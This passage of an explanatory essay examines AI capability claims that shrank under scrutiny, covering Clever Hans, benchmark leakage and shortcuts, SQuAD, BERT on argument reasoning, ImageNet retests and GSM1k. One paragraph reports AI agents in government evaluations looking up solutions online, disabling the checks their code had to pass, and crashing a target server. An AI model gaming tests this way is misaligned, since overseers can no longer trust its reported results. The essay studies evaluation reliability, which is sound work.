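# Headline AI capability claims that shrank under later scrutiny, and lessons for forecasters

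## How an AI capability claim can shrink

An AI capability claim has two parts: a measured result, such as a test score, and the ability that people infer from it, such as reading, diagnosing disease or writing software. Investors, governments and forecasters plan around these claims. Some of the most celebrated have shrunk when other people checked them, either because the score fell or because it held up but turned out to reflect something less impressive than the claimed ability. Psychologists ran into the same problem long before computers existed, most famously with a horse called Clever Hans.

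In Berlin in 1904, a former mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse called Hans that answered questions by tapping a hoof. Hans added numbers, read number cards, spelled words and seemed to know the calendar. He also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which made fraud seem unlikely. In September, thirteen men who examined Hans, including a circus manager, reported that they had found no tricks. They had checked only whether anyone was signalling to the horse on purpose, but many people took the report to mean that Hans could think.

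The psychologist Oskar Pfungst settled the matter with tests that ran from October 13 to November 29 of that year. He compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did (Pfungst, 1911, *Clever Hans*). On the number cards, Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner knew the answer and 8% when nobody did. For sums, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the total. Pfungst then fitted him with large blinders, and Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Hans was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without noticing as the taps reached the right number.

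An earlier round of trials used smaller blinders, and in more than a third of those trials nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. He was right in 72% of these doubtful cases. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans could not see, which shows how a badly designed test can seem to support a false claim, in this case that Hans needed no visual cue.

As reported, Hans answered nearly every question correctly in front of thousands of people. The mistake was to conclude from his answers that he could do arithmetic. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a 2026 paper on the same kind of inference in AI, uses the social science term "construct" for a quantity that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. An AI capability is a construct, and a test score is only an indicator of it. In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* (2024), an essay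 disputing the *Nature* headline in its title, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that a system can outscore people on a test labelled "reading comprehension" without being better at understanding what it reads.

A high score on a "reasoning" test is weak evidence about reasoning in particular. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and compared how each test ranked the models. Two reasoning tests should agree with each other more than a reasoning test agrees with a knowledge test, but often they did not. The tests may be poor, but the same pattern would appear if a single general ability raised every score, so the finding does not make the scores worthless.

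### Three ways of shrinking

In the plainest case the number falls, as Hans's did once his questioners stopped knowing the answers.

In other cases the score is correct but shows less capability than it first seemed to. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, cite a study of a test meant to measure reading comprehension of news passages. A single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions, and only 2% required more than one. The rest were ambiguous or contained errors. Systems' scores on the test therefore measured something closer to finding the right sentence than to understanding the passage.

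A claim can also shrink when credit for a gain moves from a new method to something older. Lipton and Steinhardt give the example of a series of published improvements that researchers had credited to new neural network designs. Gábor Melis and colleagues showed that the gains came from better tuning, meaning the choice of settings such as the speed of learning. With equal tuning, a design hardly modified since 1997 performed best. The scores had really risen, but anyone forecasting from the flow of new designs was extrapolating the wrong trend. Researchers look for the source of a gain by ablation, which means removing one part of a system or its input and measuring how much worse the result gets.

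In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) re-examined studies in which complex models seemed to predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. After they corrected data-handling errors, the advantage nearly disappeared.

### How a benchmark works, and where it goes wrong

Most capability claims rest on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. ImageNet, for example, tests how well programs name the object in a photograph. Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes the basic method as splitting the data in two, letting developers do whatever they like with the training set, and ranking their models on the test set. A hospital with 10,000 labelled X-rays might use 8,000 for training and keep 2,000 for the test.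 The score on those 2,000 is informative only if they are new to the model and resemble the cases it will meet later.

Leakage is information in the training or input data that would not be available in real use and that inflates the result. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. Their running list of affected papers, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 by May 2024.

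Contamination is leakage in which test questions or answers were in the training data. A language model trained on a web page of exam questions and answers may simply reproduce those answers when tested on that exam. Contamination can also involve images, and copies that are not exact. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) notes that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a popular set of small pictures, have near-duplicates in the training set.

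A shortcut is a pattern that gives right answers on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. The standard example, in Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues' *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), is a program that recognises cows by the grass around them and fails when the cow is on a beach. To show why ordinary testing misses shortcuts, they also trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore tell them apart equally well by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules also pass a test set drawn from the same source, because it has the same regularities. The network dropped to guessing only when Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes,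 which showed that it had learned position.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that nobody should credit a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result. This seems right as a rule about the burden of proof, but it does not show that a shortcut is always the explanation. They also say that neural networks may well acquire high-level abilities.

The baseline is the older method, simple rule or human group that a new result is compared with. A weak baseline makes the new result look more impressive. Leech and colleagues point out that when Anthropic launched its Claude 3 models in 2024, it compared them with GPT-4 even though the stronger GPT-4 Turbo was already available.

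Finally, a score depends on the grader, which is the program, model or person that decides whether an answer is correct. For coding tasks, the grader is usually a set of automatic tests run on the submitted code. A grader can be too lax and pass code that does not work, or use a wrong answer key and fail a correct answer. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) describes physics benchmarks on which leading models appeared to get half or more of the questions wrong. When physicists regraded the answers, they found that the models were close to the top of the scale on leading tests.

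### The retained share

When the number falls, it helps to know how much of the claim is left. A raw comparison of scores misleads, because some of any score comes free. On a test with four choices per question, blind guessing earns 25%. The retained share takes that floor out of both results:

retained share = (later result − floor) ÷ (first result − floor)

Suppose a model scores 85% on a four-choice test and 70% on a retest. Guessing would score 25% on average, so the first result is 60 points above chance and the second is 45 points above it. The retained share is therefore 45/60, or 75%, whereas dividing 70 by 85 would give 82%. For Hans's number cards, the retained share is zero if one accepts Pfungst's view that the 8% Hans got right unaided was luck.

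The share of a claim that survives depends heavily on which floor is chosen. Suppose that always picking the longest answer would earn 60% on both versions of the toy test. If that rule sets the floor, the model keeps only 10 of its 25 points above it, or 40%. When the original score is close to the floor, small changes in score can swing the share widely. On a four-choice test, where guessing earns 25%, a drop from 30% to 27% leaves only 40% of the claim, although the three-point drop may be noise.

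Noise affects bigger scores too. On a test of 100 questions, a system with a true success rate of 85% will score below 78% or above 92% about one time in twenty. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, reports that only 16% of the 445 benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The measure is most misleading when the second test is harder than the first. Hardt reports that model rankings tend to carry over from one image dataset to another, but accuracies do not, even when the datasets are similar. A model may therefore score lower on new questions because they are harder. One way to check is to give both tests to people, or to a system that cannot have seen either. If people in the toy case fell from 90% to 75%, their retained share would be 77%, and the model's retained share of 75% would be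 no evidence that its first score was inflated.

The retained share also reflects a claim's shrinkage only when the score falls. If someone had repeated von Osten's demonstrations exactly, his horse Hans would have kept his whole score, even though he could not do arithmetic.

### Error, selection and gaming

Honest researchers can also produce inflated results. Leech and colleagues list 44 questionable practices and judge whether each could plausibly happen by accident. Ten mainly stop outsiders from checking a result, two amplify other faults, and the remaining 32 fall into three families.

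| Family | Practices | Plausibly accidental | One that could be an accident | One that could not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 10 | 8 | Test questions turn up in text gathered from the web | Developers obtain the private answers to a test |
| Cherrypicking | 10 | 5 | Researchers tune a rival method less than their own | Researchers cut down the benchmark until their model wins |
| Misreporting | 12 | 5 | A model billed as working without examples had examples in its training data | A general claim rests on one narrow benchmark |

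Most contamination cases are honest errors, because nobody can read through a training set of that size. Intent is harder to judge in selective reporting. A team tries many settings, publishes the best run and may sincerely believe in it. But the best of many runs is ahead partly by luck, so its score tends to overstate the true value. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it can happen without bad faith.

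A claim can also shrink when it emerges that the developer deliberately gamed the benchmark. Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its benchmark scores. In an interview summarised by The Decoder, Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the results "were fudged a little bit".

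An AI system may also game a test without its developer intending it. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched the logs of tests that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had run on AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Some agents had looked up solutions online, and others had disabled the checks that their code was supposed to pass. On one security benchmark, agents succeeded by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw in at least 4.8% of the logs. On two better-known benchmarks, the measured rate for each kind of cheating was 0.3% of the logs or less, though these figures are also lower bounds. Those rates are too small to overturn most headline scores, but they could change the ranking of models with similar scores.

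In their catalogue, Leech and colleagues show that each practice is possible, often with a real example, but they do not estimate how common any of them is or how much it adds to a score. They also do not argue that most reported performance is spurious. The motive matters to a forecaster mainly because it affects what outsiders can find. Honest mistakes often show up in released code and data, but discarded runs leave no trace in a published paper, so exposing them usually takes a new test.

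Different faults call for different checks. Questions written after a model's training expose memorised answers, and audits of training data, test questions and graders find leaks and marking errors. To see whether a new method is really an improvement, researchers compare it with properly tuned older methods, or look again at the people it was said to beat. Trials in hospitals and software teams test whether the ability holds up in real use, and specialists check claimed discoveries in science and mathematics for errors and for results already published. Pfungst's check, which needs the least equipment, is to withhold or alter part of the input and see whether the answers are still correct.

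## Tests that withhold or alter the input

Pfungst's method is easy to apply to machines. If a test measures reading, a system should do badly when it gets the questions without the passage. Researchers can also provide the full passage but change a detail that should affect the answer, or add one that should not.

If a system scores well without the passage, the benchmark contains a shortcut, so withholding the passage mostly tests the benchmark. Altering a detail tests the system, because it shows whether its answers depend on that detail. People often confuse these two findings, and a collection of horse photographs shows why they shouldn't.

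### Photographs and brain signals

For years, researchers compared image-recognition programs on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in 20 categories. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two programs trained on it, a Fisher vector classifier (an older design that works from statistics of small image patches) and a deep neural network. The two recognized horses about equally well. Their average precision, which measures how well a program ranks the right pictures ahead of the wrong ones, was 80.5% and 81.6% respectively.

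Lapuschkin and colleagues then made heatmaps, which mark the parts of a picture that contributed most to a decision. The heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider for the network, but for the older program they highlighted the lower left corner of certain pictures, where there was a photographer's tag. The photographs came from Flickr, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that the horse pictures very often had a copyright watermark. The watermark was on about a fifth of them, and nobody had noticed this for almost a decade.

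Altering the pictures gave stronger evidence than the heatmaps, which are themselves interpretations. When the researchers cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the older program no longer classified it as a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the program's classification changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag made almost no difference to the deep network's output.

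Both programs could have used the same shortcut, but only one did, so the presence of a shortcut in a test does not prove that a particular system relies on it. The network did have a different shortcut. It needed square pictures, so the researchers had filled out the edges by repeating the border pixels, which around an aeroplane usually meant plain blue sky. The network had learned to use this padding as a sign of an aeroplane. People looking through the heatmaps had missed this, and it was found only when software sorted the heatmaps into groups.

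The tag also can't account for all of the older program's score on horses, since four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. The program also relied on hurdles and other riding equipment. It recognised boats largely by the water below them, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a newer, deep detector that also picked up the horse watermark, along with bars, grids and fences.

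A more ambitious claim fell much further. In 2017, Spampinato and colleagues described a program that could tell which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. They reported 82.9% accuracy, against 2.5% for guessing. The earlier work they compared it with had reached 29% on an easier task.

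Six people had their EEG recorded while they each viewed 2,000 pictures, for half a second per picture. All 50 pictures of each kind of object appeared in a row, and the training and test recordings came from the same runs. EEG signals drift slowly over time for reasons unrelated to what a person sees, so a program could use the drift to identify which run a recording came from, and then name the object without any information about the picture.

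Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, repeated the experiment with one person at Purdue University. They could match the original accuracy when the pictures were grouped by kind, but accuracy fell to chance when the pictures were in random order. They then relabelled the random-order recordings, giving every recording in a run the same arbitrary label regardless of the picture. Some programs recovered these labels almost perfectly, which they could only have done from the timing.

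Li and colleagues also trained programs on five of the original six people and tested them on the sixth, and accuracy again fell to chance. This is weaker evidence, because brains and sensor fit differ from person to person, so a program that had learned something real about five people's visual signals might still fail on the sixth.

Spampinato's group replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020). They conceded that slow drift had inflated the 2017 figure, and reported about 50% after filtering it out. They argued that Li's volunteer had sat through more than 23 minutes without a break and had probably stopped paying attention, so the recordings contained little except drift. They also tested for drift in their own data, using recordings made while volunteers looked at a blank screen for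 ten seconds between runs. If drift explained their results, a program should have matched these blank recordings to the neighbouring run, but it did so only slightly more often than chance.

But when Palazzo and colleagues showed the pictures in random order, they got chance accuracy too. They had used fairly little data, so they could have missed a weak signal. For *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (2020), Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues addressed this by recording one man's responses to 40,000 pictures in random order, over ten sessions of about six hours each. Their best program reached 5.1%, reliably better than the 2.5% expected from guessing, but the retained share is (5.1 − 2.5) ÷ (82.9 − 2.5), or about 3%. The type of network that Spampinato's group had used scored 2.2%, no better than chance.

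Palazzo and colleagues could answer that random order makes the task harder, since brain signals are clearer when similar pictures are shown together, and this may well explain some of the fall. Their filtered result of 50% would put the retained share at 59%, but it still comes from pictures grouped by category, and filtering may not remove every trace of timing. The random-order result seems the better guide to what a program could do in use, where pictures would not come grouped by category.

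*Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) raises the same suspicion about a dataset in which programs identify handwritten letters from EEG. Many of the errors are between letters that are next to each other in the alphabet, such as f and g, and not only between letters drawn in a similar way. We would expect this pattern if volunteers wrote the letters in alphabetical order and the program identified them partly by when they were written, but the pattern doesn't prove that this happened.

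### The SQuAD headlines

In January 2018, news outlets reported that computers had overtaken people at reading, in stories such as Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). The companies encouraged this claim. In an announcement on Alibaba Cloud, the scientist Luo Si called the result "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension".

The test was the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, which has more than 100,000 questions about passages from Wikipedia. The system has to pick out the answer, which is always a run of words in the passage. Of the two scores, exact match counts only answers that match a reference answer word for word, while F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. On exact match, Alibaba's model scored 82.44 and Microsoft's 82.65, compared with a human score of 82.304.

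That human score came from online workers, who were paid $9 an hour and advised to answer five questions in two minutes, according to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023). That comes to 24 seconds and six cents per question. At least three workers answered each question, and *SQuAD* (2016), the paper that introduced the test, used the second answer as the human attempt and marked it against the others.

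Under exact match, a worker could lose the point by choosing slightly different words from a colleague. The SQuAD paper says most mismatches were of this sort, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) gives another example, in which one person placed the Scottish Parliament in "Edinburgh" and two others chose "Scottish Parliament building". A model trained on tens of thousands of workers' answers may learn where they usually begin and end a phrase, which helps with exact match but has little to do with understanding the passage.

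The human score also varied considerably. The 2016 paper put it at 77.0 for exact match and 86.8 for F1, while the figures in use by 2018 were 82.3 and 91.2. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival test, measured human performance on SQuAD differently and reports an F1 of 80.7. Alibaba's lead of 0.14 points means very little compared with these differences. Machines had also not yet passed the human score on F1, which they did in September 2018, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

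The language researcher Yoav Goldberg pointed out at the time that SQuAD's creators collected the human answers to check the quality of the questions. They had not set out to measure how well people read. Percy Liang, one of the creators, told The Verge (in an article reproduced on downes.ca) that even elementary school reading exercises are harder than SQuAD, because they include questions about why someone did something or what would have happened otherwise. To answer a question about when someone was born, he said, a model can detect the word "when" and search for a date.

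The progress was still real. Pranav Rajpurkar, another of the creators, said in the same article that before SQuAD nobody could have said for certain that computers would match people on factual questions about Wikipedia. Headlines limited to that claim would have needed less correction.

### Distracting sentences

Liang had published evidence that the models were matching words six months before the headlines. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Jia and Liang ended each passage with an added sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it.

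They built these sentences in four steps. Suppose the question is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" A program first swaps key words for related or opposite ones, so that "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". It then picks a false answer of the right type, here "Central Park", and combines it with the altered question to make a statement, "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Finally, online workers correct the grammar and throw out any sentence that contradicts the true answer.

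Jia and Liang tried this on 16 published models, and average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In 96.6% of the failures of the four models they studied most closely, the model had taken its answer from the added sentence. The models held up better when the question repeated a phrase from the original passage, which also suggests that they were matching words.

The figure of 36.4 overstates the problem somewhat, because for each question Jia and Liang tried up to five sentences and counted the one that did the most damage. With a single sentence chosen at random, the 16 models averaged 46.6. People did worse on the altered passages too, but not by much:

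| | Original passages | One random added sentence | Most damaging sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 models, average F1 | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People, F1 | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

When the added sentence was chosen at random, the models kept 62% of their original score and people kept 96%, so the models' losses were not simply due to confusing passages. Jia and Liang also checked 100 of one model's failures and found only one in which the added sentence could count as a correct answer. People's drop to 79.5 was mostly ordinary carelessness, since they had five chances to make a mistake.

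A developer's natural response is to train on passages that contain distracting sentences. Jia and Liang did this with one model, and its F1 on the altered passages rose from 34.8 to 70.4, close to its normal score. When they moved the added sentence from the end of the passage to the beginning and used different false answers, the score fell back to 39.2. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject a few familiar false answers. For forecasters, the lesson is that when a developer announces a fix for a weakness, the fix may cover only the published version of the test.

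SQuAD's creators responded in June 2018 with SQuAD 2.0, a harder test with more than 50,000 new questions that look answerable but have no answer in the passage. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), the paper that introduced it, reports an F1 of 66.3 for the best model and 89.5 for people. A program that always declined to answer would have scored 48.9, so the best model had closed only 43% of the gap between that baseline and human performance.

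Models closed that gap in March 2019, ten months after the first result, when they passed the human score on SQuAD 2.0. By 2020 the best had reached 93.0. The January headlines had claimed too much, but models were improving quickly, and anyone who concluded in 2018 that machines were years away from handling unanswerable questions on this kind of test would have been wrong.

### Questions without passages

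SQuAD failed the test with distracting sentences but did very well on one that withheld either the passages or the questions. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) replaced one or the other with mismatched or random text, trained a model on the altered data, and compared its score with that of a model trained on the intact data.

| Test | Everything | Question only | Passage only |
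|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN news stories | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| bAbI, task 20 | 100% | 70% | 100% |

A model needs both the question and the passage to do well on SQuAD, partly because it has to answer by selecting words from the passage. bAbI, a set of 20 artificial tasks that software generates from templates, is at the other extreme. On one of its tasks, a model that could not use the questions got every answer right. On another, a model without the passages scored 91%, compared with 93% for the full model.

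The CNN test replaces the names of people and places with codes, so a model can't rely on what it has learned about a famous person. Who-did-What leaves the names in, and Kaushik and Lipton suspect that this is why models could often pick the right person without seeing the question.

In their more startling comparisons, on the parts of the Children's Book Test where the missing word is a verb or a preposition, a model given only the question beat the same model given the whole story. But the model was weak, scoring 35% on names when a better one scored 75%. A model that makes poor use of a story loses little when the story is removed, so the result may be better evidence about the model than about the test.

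Removing the passage from SQuAD showed that models needed it to answer the questions, but adding distracting sentences showed that they used it crudely, by looking for words that resembled the question. A benchmark can pass one of these checks and fail the other, so a developer who reports only the first has not ruled out shortcuts.

### Arguments and inference

Shortcuts were common in tests of inference, in which a system gets two sentences and has to decide whether the second follows from the first. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the second sentence alone. It was right about two thirds of the time on a popular dataset, where guessing would be right one third of the time. The online workers who wrote the sentences had left clues to the answer, such as often using words like "nobody" when they had to write a contradiction.

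The following year, McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS, after the horse, to check whether trained models took this kind of shortcut. One of its pairs is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". The second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. The models usually predicted that it did, which suggests they had learned to equate shared words with a valid inference.

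The most complete collapse came on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. Each question gives a claim, a reason, and two possible assumptions, and the system has to choose the assumption that connects the reason to the claim. For example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

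BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored 77% in its best run on a task that presents a claim, a reason and two assumptions, and asks which assumption connects the reason to the claim. People without training averaged about 80%. Niven and Kao (2019) reported BERT's result in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* but doubted it, because the task seems to require knowledge of the world that BERT had not been given. When they removed the claim and the reason and gave BERT only the two assumptions, it still reached 71%. One clue to the right answer was the word "not". When only one of the two assumptions contained it, that assumption was correct 61% of the time.

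This showed that a shortcut was available and could account for most of the score. To find out whether BERT depended on it, Niven and Kao added a second version of every question, with the claim reversed (Google *is* a harmful monopoly) and the wording of the two assumptions unchanged. The assumption that had been wrong was now right. A system that ignores the claim will choose the same assumption both times and get exactly one of the two questions right.

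BERT's best accuracy fell from 77.0% to 53.3%, where guessing would score 50%. It kept (53.3 − 50) ÷ (77.0 − 50), or about 12%, of its margin over guessing. Both figures are the best of many runs, so the winner's curse applies. Median accuracy fell from 71.2% to 50.5%, which leaves about 2% of the margin.

Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. That seems close to right for these trained models, but it is a weaker conclusion about what BERT could have learned, because its training set had only 1,210 examples and was full of misleading clues. They also give no human score on the mirrored questions, although a large drop is unlikely because the task's designers wrote each wrong assumption to support the opposite claim.

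*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) came close to finding the problem. It reports that when the researchers added mirrored questions to the training data, their models did no better than guessing. The researchers took this as a sign that nobody could solve the task just by looking at the words. With hindsight, a better reading is that the models had relied on the words all along and could only guess once the mirrored questions cancelled out the clues.

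### Later models

These checks still work on newer systems, although BERT is long out of date and its failures are no guide to what models can do now. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple varied the names and numbers in a well-known set of school mathematics problems. Scores differed between versions and tended to be lower when the numbers changed. In another version, they added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, much as Jia and Liang had done seven years earlier. One problem about counting kiwis mentioned that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five.

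Every model tested lost accuracy on problems with an irrelevant clause added. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason step by step before it answers, lost much less than small open models did. That is some reason to expect the weakness to fade as models improve, though it doesn't show how later models perform. It's also fair to ask how people would have done, since schoolchildren learn that every number in a word problem is there for a reason, and some of them would use the irrelevant number too.

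One way to check a model that accepts images is to remove the image. Kaushik and Lipton mention that Goyal and colleagues had found shortcuts in tests with questions about images by 2017. In *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), Chen and colleagues repeated the check with much stronger models and found that leading models still scored well above chance on several popular benchmarks without any images.

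Chen and colleagues point to two causes. Some questions can be answered from the text or general knowledge alone, and others probably appeared in the models' training data. Removing the image doesn't show which cause applies to a question, but the two need different corrections, because a guessable question is a flaw for every system that takes the test, while a memorised one inflates the scores only of models that have seen it before.

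## Retests on questions the system has not seen

A model that has memorised the answers to a test should do worse on new questions of the same kind, so writing new questions is an obvious way to check for memorisation. New questions can also expose the winner's curse, which inflates scores when researchers test many models on the same test set and keep the best, even if no answers have leaked.

Probability theory limits how far this can go if researchers fix all the models before they see any scores. Suppose k models each answer n questions drawn at random. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model's score is within ε of its true accuracy, where

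ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that one model's score is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The chance that at least one of k models is off by that much is at most k times this bound. Setting 2ke^(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

With 1,000 models, 10,000 questions and δ = 0.05, ε is about 2.3 points. For a single model it would be 1.4 points, so trying a thousand models adds less than one point to the possible error. The number of questions matters much more. On a test with only 30 questions, ε is about 42 points, so the best of 1,000 scores would mean very little.

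In practice, researchers look at the scores before they design the next model, so the limit no longer holds. Suppose someone submits 1,000 sheets of random guesses to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions. About half the sheets score slightly below 50%, and the person reverses every answer on those. A final sheet made from the majority answer to each question will then score about 60%, but it would do no better than chance on new questions. That ten-point inflation is more than four times the limit for models fixed in advance.

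By 2019, researchers had been tuning models on the same image tests for almost a decade, and many people assumed that this had inflated the scores.

### ImageNet rebuilt

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they collected photographs from Flickr, the original source, with roughly the same upload dates as the original pictures. Online workers then picked out the photographs that belonged to a given category from grids of 48. The share of workers who pick a photograph is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how easy it is to recognise. Recht and colleagues included original ImageNet pictures in the grids so they could choose new pictures with a similar spread of selection frequencies. The new set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 photographs, ten for each category.

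All the models were less accurate on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, which is 87% of its original score. Chance can't explain a drop that large, because the sampling error with 10,000 pictures is about one point.

But the ranking of the models hardly changed. AlexNet, the network that made ImageNet famous in 2012, lost 12.5 points, while the best model of 2018 lost 10.7. If years of tuning had fitted models to the old pictures, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.7. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning might have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which this evidence would not reveal.

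"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" suggests that models scored lower on its new test set more likely because the pictures were a little harder than because the models had overfitted to the original test. On a second new test set, made from the photographs that workers had picked most often, models scored about 2 points higher than on the original. The two new sets came from the same pool and had correct labels, yet average accuracy on them differed by 14 points.

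ImageNetV2's selection frequencies matched the original's, so it was still unclear why it was harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the matching had gone wrong. The paper explains the error with two piles of coins, one whose coins always land heads and one whose coins are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time. These look just like the coins in the first pile, but they will land heads only half the time from then on.

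Each photograph's selection frequency came from only about ten workers, so luck affected it in the same way. Most of the Flickr candidates were poorer pictures than those in ImageNet, which its creators had already filtered. A high frequency was therefore more likely to be due to luck for a Flickr picture than for an ImageNet one. Recht's team had found average frequencies of 71% for the old pictures and 73% for the new ones. When Engstrom and colleagues measured again with 40 workers per picture, the averages were 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones.

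The winner's curse affected the retest and made the original scores look far more inflated than they were. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this bias, 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. If the same correction applies to the best model, the share of its original score that it kept rises from 87% to about 96%.

One test can evidently be harder than another for machines without being harder for people, so giving both tests to people doesn't always reveal the difference. Recht and colleagues tried this with the CIFAR-10 pictures that were hardest for models, and people did about equally well on the old and new ones.

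### Kaggle's hidden scores

Test reuse is easier to study when someone sets aside part of the test from the beginning. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, routinely does this. Contestants see their scores on the public part of the test during the competition and on the private part only at the end. If Kaggle divides the questions at random, the private part should cover the same topics and be no harder, so a gap between the two scores is good evidence of overfitting to the public questions.

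*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private leaderboard scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It found little sign that the public scores were inflated. Even among the top entries, where inflation should be greatest, the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy.

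The exceptions mostly had an obvious cause. In a contest on decoding brain recordings, the organisers split the test data by person instead of at random. Another contest had 209 public questions and 3,307 submissions. The formula for models fixed in advance allows an error of about 17 points with those numbers, and the error may be larger when contestants can see their scores.

Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why reusing a test has done so little harm. Researchers mostly try similar models that make similar mistakes, so they have fewer ways to fit a test by accident than the number of attempts implies. They also tend to build only on clear improvements, which limits how much they learn about individual questions. Neither habit gives much protection if the training data contains the questions.

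The result surprised Kaggle's staff. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, describe leakage as the more serious problem. In one contest to detect simulated alien signals in radio telescope data, contestants could read the answers from the files' timestamps. Every major language model the researchers tested could describe the contents of standard Kaggle test sets in detail. They recommend treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone puts it online or sends it to a model, and they accept that this makes results harder to reproduce.

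### New arithmetic problems

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, tested whether models had memorised answers to GSM8K, the school mathematics problems that Apple's researchers altered for GSM-Symbolic. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from AI. The writers saw three GSM8K problems and had to write others that took the same number of steps. A second person solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. It also dropped some problems so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's, because large numbers are harder for models.

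Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the two sets were alike. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 problems from the new set and 4.1 from the old one, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two older language models with little or no exposure to GSM8K also scored about the same on both sets, although models that old can solve few such problems.

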